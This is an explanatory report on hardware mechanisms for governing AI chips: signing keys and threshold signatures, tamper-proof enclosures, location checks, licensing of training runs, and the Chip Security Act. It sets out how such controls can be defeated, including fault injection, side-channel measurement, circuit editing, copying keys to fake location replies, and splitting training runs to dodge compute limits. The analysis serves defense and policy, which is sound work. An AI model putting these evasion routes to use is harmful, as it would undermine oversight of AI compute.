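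In 2023, a ransomware group published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard on more than 100 MSI products. Boot Guard checks a computer's first firmware at start-up. The matching public keys were fixed in fuses, so MSI couldn't replace them on computers it had already sold. The same would be true of the public key in Petrie's blocks.

In 2022, hackers published two signing keys that Nvidia had used for Windows software. The certificates for both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with the keys, and criminals used them to disguise malware. A key can therefore remain dangerous long after its owner has stopped using it. The leak didn't let anyone sign firmware for Nvidia's AI chips.

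A more recent case shows how slowly revocation can work even when no key has leaked. Microsoft signs small start-up programs called shims, which let Linux run on PCs that use secure boot. The security company ESET found 11 shims with decade-old flaws that let an attacker bypass secure boot. Microsoft revoked them on 9 June 2026, about four months after ESET reported them. The certificate behind their signatures expired later that month, but Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure* (2026) explains that expiry does not affect secure boot's signature check. A computer rejects the old shims only after it receives the revocation list. Until then, an attacker can bring an old shim even to a computer that never had one.

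### Keeping the signing key in a vault

The standard defense is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that generates a key and signs with it internally. A thief who breaks into the surrounding network can't copy the key, but may be able to send the module false requests, which it will sign just as it signs real ones.

The harm from such a break-in depends on the type of license. In Petrie's firmware design, licenses have serial numbers, so the intruder can sign future ones in advance. Five years of weekly licenses for 10,000 chips would take 2.6 million signatures, or about 43 minutes at 1,000 signatures a second. The chips could then run for five years, even after the authorizer had removed the intruder. If each license had to match a fresh nonce from the chip, the intruder could license only the chips that requested a license during the break-in.

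A daily limit on signatures would also help. Those 10,000 chips need about 1,430 licenses a day, so the authorizer could set the module to stop at 2,000. Signing all 2.6 million would then take more than three and a half years.

### Signing by two out of three

An authorizer can also divide control of the key among several organizations and require a quorum, or minimum number, of them to sign. Petrie gives two-thirds of the approved regulators as an example. The simplest method is to put three public keys on the chip and have it require valid signatures for any two. Or the organizations can each hold part of one private key and produce a single ordinary signature together.

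The toy RSA key shows how the second method works. Its private number was 7, and the signature on the message "4" was 16. Suppose regulators A, B and C split the 7 separately for each pair. A and B hold 3 and 4, A and C hold 2 and 5, and B and C hold 1 and 6. To sign, each member of a pair raises the message to the power of its own number, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The pair then multiplies the two remainders, divides by 33 again and keeps the remainder, which is 16.

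| Pair | Private parts | Separate results | Joint signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 and 4 | 31 and 25 | 16 |
| A and C | 2 and 5 | 16 and 1 | 16 |
| B and C | 1 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 16 |

Every pair produces the correct signature without anyone assembling the 7 in one place. A thief who robbed only A would have 3 and 2, but not the part that goes with either. These toy numbers are small enough to guess, but real parts are hundreds of digits long. Practical methods also give each regulator just one part, which works with any partner.

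A single joint signature suits Petrie's blocks because each block needs only one public key and one signature check. The regulators can also replace their parts without changing the public key. If A discovers a theft, all three can divide the 7 in new ways and destroy their old parts. The stolen parts are then useless unless the thief has also obtained a matching old part from B or C.

### The price of more signatures

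Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes lawful users more likely to lose service. The next table assumes, for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one signer's key in a year, that each signer is out of service on 2% of days, and that these events are independent across signers.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Share of days without enough signers |
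|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.008% |

With three regulators, requiring three signatures instead of two makes theft about 60 times less likely. But the authorizer then could not issue licenses on about 21 days a year, compared with less than half a day under the two-of-three rule. Requiring three of five signatures reduces both theft and downtime compared with two of three, but it requires two more secure sites and agreement among more organizations.

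The two-of-three risk of 0.7% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all three regulators bought the same security module, and there were a 1% chance each year of someone finding a flaw that exposed every key in it, the risk would rise to about 1.7%. Different equipment and separate staff would therefore protect better than a fourth or fifth signer with the same module.

Signers can also refuse to sign on purpose, so under a three-of-three rule, any one government could stop every chip. A two-of-three rule removes that veto but lets two governments license chips over the third's objection. The choice of quorum in an agreement between rivals is therefore partly political.

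### Recovering after a theft

Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips are divided into 100 equal batches, one stolen key exposes 10,000 chips. This helps only if the thief can't take several keys at once, so storing all 100 keys in the same module would remove much of the benefit.

Revoking a stolen key works better for attestation than for licensing. The verifier checks a chip's certificate on its own computer, so it can reject a stolen attestation key as soon as it learns of the theft. The chip checks licenses itself, so an owner with forged licenses can refuse any update that revokes the stolen key.

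Short validity periods have a similar limit. If an attestation certificate lasts a month, a thief must obtain a new one when it expires, because the verifier has a reliable clock. Short licenses limit how long a chip can run on a license that someone obtained by deception, but they don't stop a thief who has the authorizer's private key and can sign new ones.

The authorizer also has to discover the theft. One sign would be a chip reporting that it had used license 60 when the authorizer had issued only 50. The reports Petrie proposes as a defense against stockpiling could expose forgeries this way. But an owner who had also extracted the chip's attestation key could report any number, so the check would catch only forgers who lacked that key.

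### When the authorizer can't sign

An attacker can stop lawful users by destroying the authorizer's key, without having to copy it. Petrie warns that if every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently. The chipmaker could still replace a public key stored in firmware, but chips with the key built into their wiring would become useless once their last licenses ran out.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, but every backup gives a thief another target, and someone must also protect the keys that decrypt it. A quorum makes it easier to guard against both loss and theft. Under the two-of-three rule, the authorizer can keep working if a fire destroys one regulator's part, and a thief who finds one part can't sign anything. The other two regulators should replace the missing part quickly, because losing a second part would destroy the key.

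Broken communications are less serious, since the authorizer can still sign once the requests reach it. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, and emergency channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. For a data center with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip, one round of elliptic-curve signatures is about 64 gigabytes. A satellite link carrying 100 megabits a second could deliver them in an hour and a half.

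Quantum-resistant signatures would make that much harder. With ML-DSA-44, the same round would total about 2.4 terabytes and take more than two days to arrive. If each license covered only half a day of work, the chips would use up their allowances several times faster than the link could renew them. The data center would need licenses that cover more work, a faster link, or physical delivery of the signatures on a disk.

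## Tampering with the chip and the cost of unlocking many

An owner who can't guess or steal a key can still try to change how the chip behaves, for example by disturbing the circuit that checks licenses or cutting the connection used to halt the chip. Some of these attacks take a laboratory and a day's work for every chip, while others take months to develop but only minutes to repeat on each additional chip.

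### Classes of physical attack

An attacker can induce a fault that makes a circuit err at a chosen moment. For instance, a brief drop in the supply voltage or a laser pulse can make a chip accept an invalid signature. A voltage attack requires access to the circuit board and fairly cheap electronics, while a laser attack also requires opening the chip's package. Finding the right moment may take months of trial and error, but the attacker can then automate the disturbance. Hobbyists unlocked Microsoft's Xbox 360 game console with small add-on boards that caused the same fault at start-up. Designers can make such attacks less reliable by having the chip repeat important checks, vary their timing and watch for unusual voltages.

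Side-channel measurement reveals secrets without changing the chip. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, so an attacker who measures them over many calculations may be able to work out a key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as within reach of well-funded non-state groups using commercial equipment. Giving each chip its own key forces the attacker to repeat the measurements on every chip. Designers can also make a calculation take the same time and power regardless of the data.

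According to the survey, Petrie's security blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, probably lack room for such protections. This matters less for most of his blocks, because they check licenses with a public key and hold no secret for an attacker to measure. Space is a more serious concern for fault detectors, which every kind of block would need.

Circuit editing permanently changes a finished chip, using a focused ion beam machine to cut a connection inside it or add a new one. Chip companies use these machines to test repairs to their designs, and some university laboratories rent them out for roughly $100 to $350 an hour. A single edit takes less than an hour, plus about a day to prepare the chip. Petrie notes that the features of AI chips are finer than most common machines can resolve. More precise machines exist, but they cost about three to five times as much to use.

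Attackers can also replace parts on the circuit board around the chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming cards for use in AI data centers. Factories can therefore do this work cheaply and in bulk, so a license check in a separate part on the board would be very vulnerable. One defense is to pair the components, so that each works only with the parts it was paired with.

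### The break-even test

Whether an attack threatens a licensing scheme depends on its cost per chip. Unlocking pays when:

*F*/*N* + *c* + *pL* < *V*

Here *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *N* is the number of chips, *c* is the cost of the work on each chip, *p* is the chance of ruining a chip, *L* is the chip's price and *V* is the value of using it unlawfully.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s and the authorizer stops renewing their licenses. Epoch AI's 2025 price for an H100 gives an *L* of $26,000. To estimate *V*, assume the company would otherwise have to rent the same computing power for three years. At the median price of $1.60 an hour in Sarı's index, the rent would be about $42,000 per chip, or $40,000 after subtracting the cost of the electricity the company's own chip would use.

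The development cost per chip shrinks as the number of chips grows, but *c* and *pL* do not. If *c* + *pL* exceeds $40,000, the attack loses money however many chips the company has. If the sum is close to zero, even an attack that is expensive to develop is profitable once it covers enough chips.

The next table compares three attacks on the 10,000 chips. The development costs and the 10% chance of ruining a chip with one edit are illustrative assumptions. In the last row, each edit takes half an hour at $100 an hour and has a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip.

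| Attack | *F* | *F*/*N* | *c* | *pL* | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firmware flaw shared by all chips | $1 million | $100 | $10 | $0 | $110 |
| One circuit edit per chip | $10 million | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,600 | $4,600 |
| 1,000 circuit edits per chip | $10 million | $1,000 | $50,000 | $16,400 | $67,400 |

An attack that uses the shared firmware flaw is profitable from the 26th chip onward. To make it unprofitable even across the whole fleet, the designer would have to raise the cost of developing the attack to about $400 million. That would be hard to guarantee, since a researcher might find the flaw by luck or with an AI system.

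The thousand edits cost far more than the chip is worth to the company. The simple test understates the loss, because a ruined chip produces no value. About 63% of the chips would fail, so the expected value per chip is only $14,700, less than the $16,400 in expected damage. The attack would lose money even if the laboratory worked for free.

This result depends heavily on the laboratory's skill. If each edit had a 99.99% chance of leaving the chip intact, only about 10% of chips would fail. The attack would then be worthwhile if each edit took less than about 20 minutes. A designer who relies on many blocks therefore needs evidence of how often edits fail on the actual chip.

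The middle row matters for schemes with a single point of failure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls editing or probing thousands of chips one by one "economically implausible" even for highly capable attackers. But at one edit per chip, unlocking all 10,000 would cost about $46 million, or $4,600 per chip, each worth $40,000 in use. More precise machines would add at most a couple of thousand dollars per chip. The survey's conclusion is convincing only if each chip needs many edits, or if a single edit is much harder on an advanced chip than these prices suggest.

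Some attackers care about more than the rental value. The $1 billion secret project that Petrie describes could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. It would have to start with about 27,000 chips to end up with 10,000 that still work after a thousand edits each, and it would spend roughly $1.8 billion. It would also need about 1,550 machines running nonstop for a year. A government might find the money, but would struggle to keep a project of that size secret.

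### What each defense raises

Each defense affects particular terms in the test, and a scheme is strongest when it raises the costs that recur with every chip.

| Defense | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware review and varied circuit designs | Raises *F* | A missed flaw still unlocks every chip that has it |
| Random timing and fault detectors | Raise *F*, and raise *c* if attempts become unreliable | Another kind of disturbance may go unnoticed |
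| A different secret in each chip | Raises *c* | Doesn't protect a check that the attacker can bypass |
| Thousands of security blocks | Raise *c* and *p* | The blocks may share a flaw |
| Sealed enclosure with sensors | Raises *F* and *c* | One opening may expose several chips |
| Tamper response that destroys the chip | Raises *p* | False alarms destroy lawful owners' chips |
| Tamper evidence and inspection | Adds an expected penalty | Inspectors have to find the chip |
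| Frequent redesigns | Reduce *N* | Old chips remain in use |

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that ordinary product cycles already help with the last of these. If chipmakers release a new generation every two years and fix known flaws each time, attackers have to start again and can spread the cost of developing each attack over fewer chips.

A public test shows the limits of fault detectors. Raspberry Pi, a British computer maker, invited hackers to attack its RP2350 microcontroller, which has circuits that detect voltage disturbances. Results published in January 2025 showed that one researcher got past these circuits by using a laser rather than disturbing the voltage. Another team used a focused ion beam to read secret bits from the chip's antifuses. The RP2350 is a cheap chip with much larger features than an H100, so the same work on an AI chip would be harder. But any design that stores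 secrets in antifuses could be vulnerable to similar attacks, including Petrie's blocks that use symmetric keys or no cryptography.

### Inside the flexHEG enclosure

The flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues would seal the AI chip, its memory and its other components in one enclosure with the guarantee processor that supervises the chip. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure before measuring or modifying anything inside.

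The enclosure's walls could contain a mesh of fine conductors. Drilling through the mesh or touching it with a probe would change its electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), which a sensor would detect. A small radio transmitter inside could also reveal an intruding object through changes in the reflected waves, although *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that tests of one such prototype had used only metal probes. Other sensors could detect laser light, radiation, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes. If several sensors could each trigger a response, an attacker couldn't defeat the protection by disabling only one.

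The response to tampering begins by erasing the secrets on both processors, including the private key that signs attestations. This prevents the owner from copying the key or sending false reports, but doesn't necessarily stop the chip from computing. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues therefore proposed also disabling the chip permanently. Their 2025 overview makes that step optional.

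*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways to disable the chip:

- Capacitors could release a surge of voltage that burns out essential circuits. This wouldn't require changes to the AI chip, so engineers could add it to existing products.
- The chip could switch thousands or millions of built-in antifuses to a setting in which it can't work. The chipmaker would have to design them into the chip.
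- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot when ignited, could destroy the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

Other engineers have proposed destroying the chip with commercial detonators from the oil industry, which cost about $9 each, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Data center operators might well object to keeping 100,000 small explosives in a building.

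Tamper sensors need power, so the enclosure needs a battery for shipping, storage and power cuts. The designer has to decide whether a dead battery triggers the tamper response. If it does, a chip left too long in a warehouse is ruined. If it doesn't, an attacker can wait for the battery to run down and then open the enclosure without triggering the response.

A physically unclonable function is an alternative that doesn't need a battery. It generates a key from small manufacturing differences in an object, in this case the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those differences and destroys the key, so if the chip's firmware is encrypted with that key, the chip can no longer start. But an attacker who obtained an unencrypted copy of the firmware might be able to use it on every chip, and a single employee could leak it. Generating the key can also take several seconds, so the enclosure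 would still need active sensors to stop a fast attack while the chip is running.

### Heat, repairs and the size of the enclosure

Companies have sold sealed security modules for decades, but AI chips produce much more heat. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. With air cooling, the air could flow through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

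A sealed enclosure would make repairs harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians can normally open a server and replace a faulty part, but if the enclosure were sealed, they might have to replace the whole unit. Alternatively, the manufacturer could include spare chips so the unit kept working after a few failures.

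Larger enclosures are easier to design but less secure per chip. Suppose an attacker must spend $100,000 to open an enclosure without triggering a response. If the enclosure holds one H100, worth $40,000, the attack loses money. If it holds 72 chips, as one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks does, the cost falls to about $1,400 per chip and the attack becomes profitable.

The cost of opening the best enclosures is unknown. When *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* appeared in April 2025, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for security modules. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. According to the report, governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Without that estimate, designers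 can't tell whether an enclosure would prevent large-scale unlocking or only slow it.

Sensor meshes are improving. In research published in 2026, a team built a circuit that sends electrical pulses through a mesh and identifies the mesh from the echoes. The circuit's components cost less than €10, and the mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board. The prototype detected every attack in several categories, including contact with a measuring probe and fine soldering. A test on an AI server would also have to show that heat, vibration and years of aging don't cause false alarms. No public report describes an independent attack on a sealed enclosure around a working data center AI chip.

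*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise describes major technical challenges and serious tradeoffs in making AI chips tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" to mean that tampering is impossible within the budget and capabilities of any relevant opponent. Under this definition, the same enclosure could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but only tamper-resistant against a government.

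### Leaving a mark or disabling the chip

Tamper evidence leaves a mark that an inspector can find later. For example, a seal might break visibly when someone opens a server, while cameras record who was in the room. Tamper response acts immediately, without an inspector.

Tamper evidence is easier to build because it doesn't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing methods to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. Some older seals had flaws, but an attacker who could open one seal without leaving a trace would still have to repeat the work on a large share of the chips.

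Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random and recognize every broken seal, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognize only half of the broken seals, the chance falls to 78%. If the owner has tampered with only 100 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance, even if they recognized every broken seal. An owner might claim that the tampered chips were lost, so inspectors need a complete list of chips and a limit on how many can go missing.

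*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this approach against governments and compares it to international nuclear inspections. It works if the owner fears discovery and has to admit inspectors. Neither is true of a smuggler who has hidden the chips in a warehouse, or of a government that openly refuses further inspections. In those cases, only a tamper response or a lock that withstands the attack can stop the chips from working.

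A tamper response can also alert officials to an attack indirectly. Each chip could regularly send a signed message that its enclosure is intact. Once the response erased the chip's key, the chip could no longer sign these messages, and officials would have to find out why they had stopped, as with missing replies to location checks.

### The risk of false alarms

A more sensitive enclosure catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of chips suffer a false alarm each year. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would then have 16 a year, or about one every 23 days, far fewer than the nearly nine interruptions a day in Meta's training run. If every false alarm destroyed a chip, the annual loss would be about $416,000, or 0.1% of the chips' purchase price.

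An event that affects many enclosures at once would be far more expensive. A cooling failure could heat a whole room, and a power surge could reach thousands of sensors within moments. If all 16,000 chips destroyed themselves, replacing them would cost about $416 million. A saboteur might therefore try to trigger the protection deliberately, as in Cale's example of attacks on the air conditioning.

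A designer could reserve permanent destruction for clear signs of intrusion, such as a break in the mesh and an unexpected flash of light occurring together. A high temperature alone might only pause the chip until it received a new license. This would protect lawful owners from many accidents, but an attacker might avoid destruction by triggering one sensor at a time. The chip could limit such experiments by requiring an inspection after several pauses.

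### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop buyers from using its chips for a particular purpose. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. It said the driver, the firmware and the chip authenticated one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

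The limit failed within about three weeks, when Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lacked part of it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners who had copied it could keep using it. From May, Nvidia sold revised cards that didn't work with that driver. By August, independent mining software had recovered about 70% of the normal speed on limited cards. In May 2022, about 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, the cryptocurrency mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them.

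Neither failure required a physical attack. Miners only had to download a program, so *c* was almost zero and they were unlikely to ruin a card. They also had a strong motive until September 2022, when Ethereum ended mining and *V* disappeared.

The mining software is weak evidence that operating licenses can be bypassed, because it worked by avoiding detection as mining, and a license meter counts every kind of work.

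The accidental driver is a more serious precedent. If a chipmaker mistakenly signed firmware that lacked a license check, secure boot would accept it. Rollback protection wouldn't help if the faulty version had a higher number than the one already on the chip. As with any firmware flaw, owners could then refuse to install the fix. A company could reduce this risk by requiring several people to test and sign each release. Petrie's hardwired blocks would also limit the damage.

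### A console that held for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One game console went on sale in November 2013. More than 12 years later, at a 2026 conference, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware protections, TechSpot reported. He used two precisely timed voltage disturbances to take control of the console's start-up code. He had to develop new tools because he couldn't see what was happening inside the console, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

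Developing the attack took between about 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. If each restart took five seconds, a million would take 58 days, which a smuggling operation could manage more easily than a hobbyist. The start-up code is part of the chip, so Microsoft can't correct it on consoles it has already sold. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use.

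The console shows that a mass-produced device can withstand more than a decade of attacks by people who have it in their homes. But unlocking one saves its owner perhaps a few hundred dollars on games, about a hundredth of the value estimated here for an H100. An equally well-protected AI chip would attract much better-funded attackers, although it might have to resist them for only about three years, the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume.

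## What the governance proposals require of the security

How well an AI chip must resist attack depends on what a rule is for and who wants to break it. A location check can be useful if it exposes most smuggled shipments, even though a government could probably fool it. Under a treaty, each side has to be convinced that the other side's government isn't cheating. The table lists the main proposals by the strength of the opponent, weakest first.

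| Purpose | Main opponent | What the mechanism must achieve | If it partly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting smuggled chips | Smugglers using shell companies | Reveal that a shipment has moved | Some shipments go unnoticed |
| Disabling stolen or diverted chips | Smugglers with the chips in a workshop | Make unlocking cost more than the chip is worth | Some chips keep working |
| Licensing large training runs | A company or secret project with perhaps $1 billion | Stop thousands of unlicensed chips from working together | A single unlicensed model may do serious harm |
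| Verifying agreements between rival states | A government with its own laboratories and perhaps chip factories | Give the other side confidence that no large violation has occurred | The agreement may collapse |

### Twenty mechanisms and three classes of attacker

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, sorts 20 mechanisms into three groups. Seven monitor computing, such as by measuring a data center's electricity use. Six verify claims, such as by remote attestation or physical inspection. The other seven, including off-switches and export controls, enforce rules. Ansari rates how ready each mechanism is and how well it suits four settings: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty among many, and voluntary industry rules.

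According to Ansari's ratings, a domestic regulator can manage mostly with cloud companies' billing records and identity checks, which already exist or need only ordinary engineering. A treaty, however, needs meters on the chips, proof of how a company trained a model, and off-switches, all of which still require research. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that secret projects may be further ahead.

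Ansari also divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also measure or disturb selected chips. Governments can edit circuits, or plant a flaw at the factory that affects every chip made there. Against the first two tiers, Ansari thinks security is sufficient if it makes breaking a rule cost more than obeying it. Against governments, the goal is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

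### Detecting smuggled chips

In 2026, US authorities arrested employees of the server maker Supermicro over alleged chip smuggling to China. A letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton cites the case in arguing for location checks. Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* puts the value of the chips at $2.5 billion. At Epoch AI's price of $26,000 each, that would buy about 96,000 H100s, or 40 times as many chips as the smuggler in Malaysia ordered. The real number is probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts.

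Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and a major Nvidia customer, also faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The company says it complies with export law and will cooperate with US authorities.

In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant next to China's existing computing capacity, Infobae reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer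 it expected to divert them.

A check meant to detect large shipments can be wrong about many individual chips and still work. Suppose a company owns 2,400 chips, and about 2% of chips miss each monthly check because of ordinary faults. Officials would expect about 48 missing replies each month. If a smuggler moved all 2,400 chips abroad and faked 90% of their replies, about 240 would still be missing, which is enough to start an investigation.

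The check fails if the smuggler can cheaply copy the key from every chip. An extraction that took a laboratory a day and cost $1,000 would add only about 4% to the price of a $26,000 chip. Officials therefore need either keys that are expensive to extract or additional evidence that doesn't rely on the keys.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips.

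In March 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 0 to send a rewritten version of the bill to the full House. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote and lists the bill as awaiting passage in both chambers.

Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). That version had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

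On 4 December, Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval negotiators needed to include all three bills in the final package the day before. Eastland also said that the bills had changed very little, but negotiators had not yet published the package, so the 180-day deadline may have changed. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, and no final vote had been reported.

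The draft would accept facility inspections, statements by companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America. Eastland describes the version in the defense package as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Act doesn't prescribe one technology. It may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. The Fund adds that audits would suit data centers with no outside connection.

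These methods depend on the chips' keys to very different degrees.

| Evidence | Does it need a key in the chip? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply signed by the chip | Yes | A copied key can answer from the wrong country |
| Timed reply from software on the host computer | No | The owner can leave the computer behind and move the chip |
| Signed inventory report | Yes | A genuine chip can send one from anywhere |
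| Visit by an inspector who reads labels | No | The owner can move labels to dummy servers |
| Sworn statement by the owner | No | The owner can lie |

If owners can choose their evidence, a smuggler will choose a sworn statement, so the Act's effect depends heavily on which evidence the Commerce Department accepts from which owners. The department could accept a statement from a large cloud company that has a lot to lose, but require a new company with an unknown owner to provide signed signals or allow a visit.

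An inspector can also combine a site visit with attestation by sending a nonce to each server and checking the chip's signed reply, instead of reading a label. The server should be disconnected from outside networks during the test, since a dummy server could otherwise forward the nonce to the real chip abroad. Fake labels would then not fool the inspector, but the owner could still move the chips after the visit.

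None of these methods shows who is using a chip, so they can't enforce a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licenses for certain shipments to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff.

### Disabling stolen or diverted chips

When Foster first proposed location checks in May 2025, he also proposed to stop chips from starting up without a proper license, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Reuters described the license check as technically more complex than tracking. Foster plans to return to it in a 2027 bill.

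The attacker's task also changes. A smuggler can defeat a location check by falsifying the report of the chip's location. Defeating a license requires making the chip work, although the smuggler can spend months on this in private. An ordinary thief may give up when the firmware requires a license, but a smuggler with 96,000 chips has much more to gain. If each chip provides $40,000 of use, unlocking them all would be worth about $3.8 billion. That exceeds the $1 billion budget of Petrie's secret project, although the smuggler lacks a government's laboratories and would want to keep most of the money. Above all, the scheme must therefore avoid any flaw that unlocks every chip at once.

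Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance instead of halting. A smuggler would need 100 chips, costing $2.6 million, to do the work of one licensed chip.

A government could also link licenses to location, so that a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is. A false alarm in the location check would then shut down a compliant chip. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends introducing requirements in stages, because companies could deploy delay-based checks soon, while other mechanisms may need years of research.

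### Licensing large training runs

Laws that set limits on training measure it in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Regulators rely on developers to report this number. Ansari notes that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify that these reports are accurate or complete.

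Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, while 100 would take nearly eight years. A licensing scheme could therefore prevent a training run of that size even if an attacker could unlock 100 chips, but not if the same attack worked on 10,000.

The scheme also has to recognize a run, which Petrie's firmware license doesn't do. The authorizer could ask the owner or count the operations in each run. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. But engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a dishonest owner.

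An owner might also divide the work so that no part reaches a limit. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could present the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. To prevent this, the meters would have to record which results passed from one job to the next, or cloud companies would have to compare their records.

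Another proposal, a "fixed set" rule, would let a chip exchange data quickly with an approved group of chips and only slowly with others. One version would restrict traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. This would make it harder to assemble smuggled chips into a large cluster, but companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can train the most advanced models. If they can, a limit on connections would slow an evader's training run but not prevent it.

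Better training methods also reduce the number of chips an attacker must unlock. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years 1,250 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. A security standard based on 10,000 chips would then be too lenient, even if attacks had not improved.

### Agreements between rival states

A state that signs an agreement may also make the chips, own them, and employ the engineers who attack them. The flexHEG proposals try to build trust under these conditions by putting a second processor in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In the first, the devices produce evidence that a state follows the rules, and the other parties decide how to respond to a violation. In the second, the devices enforce the rules automatically,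 and the parties change the rules through jointly signed updates.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a flexHEG device could certify how many operations a training run used, hashes of its training data, the methods it used, and the conditions under which a company uses the finished model. It could also help rule out undisclosed work. For example, if a group of chips could do 100 units of work in a month and the signed records explain 98, at most 2 units went to anything undisclosed.

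For the 10,000 H100s, a 2% gap amounts to about 2 × 10^23 operations a month. An owner who used the gap every month would reach 10^25 in roughly four years. The parties would therefore have to limit unexplained work over several years as well as in each month.

Automatic enforcement is more demanding because a successful attack immediately removes the limit, and because states may reject such enforcement. Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic checks on each device are unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty. They are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically possible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years.

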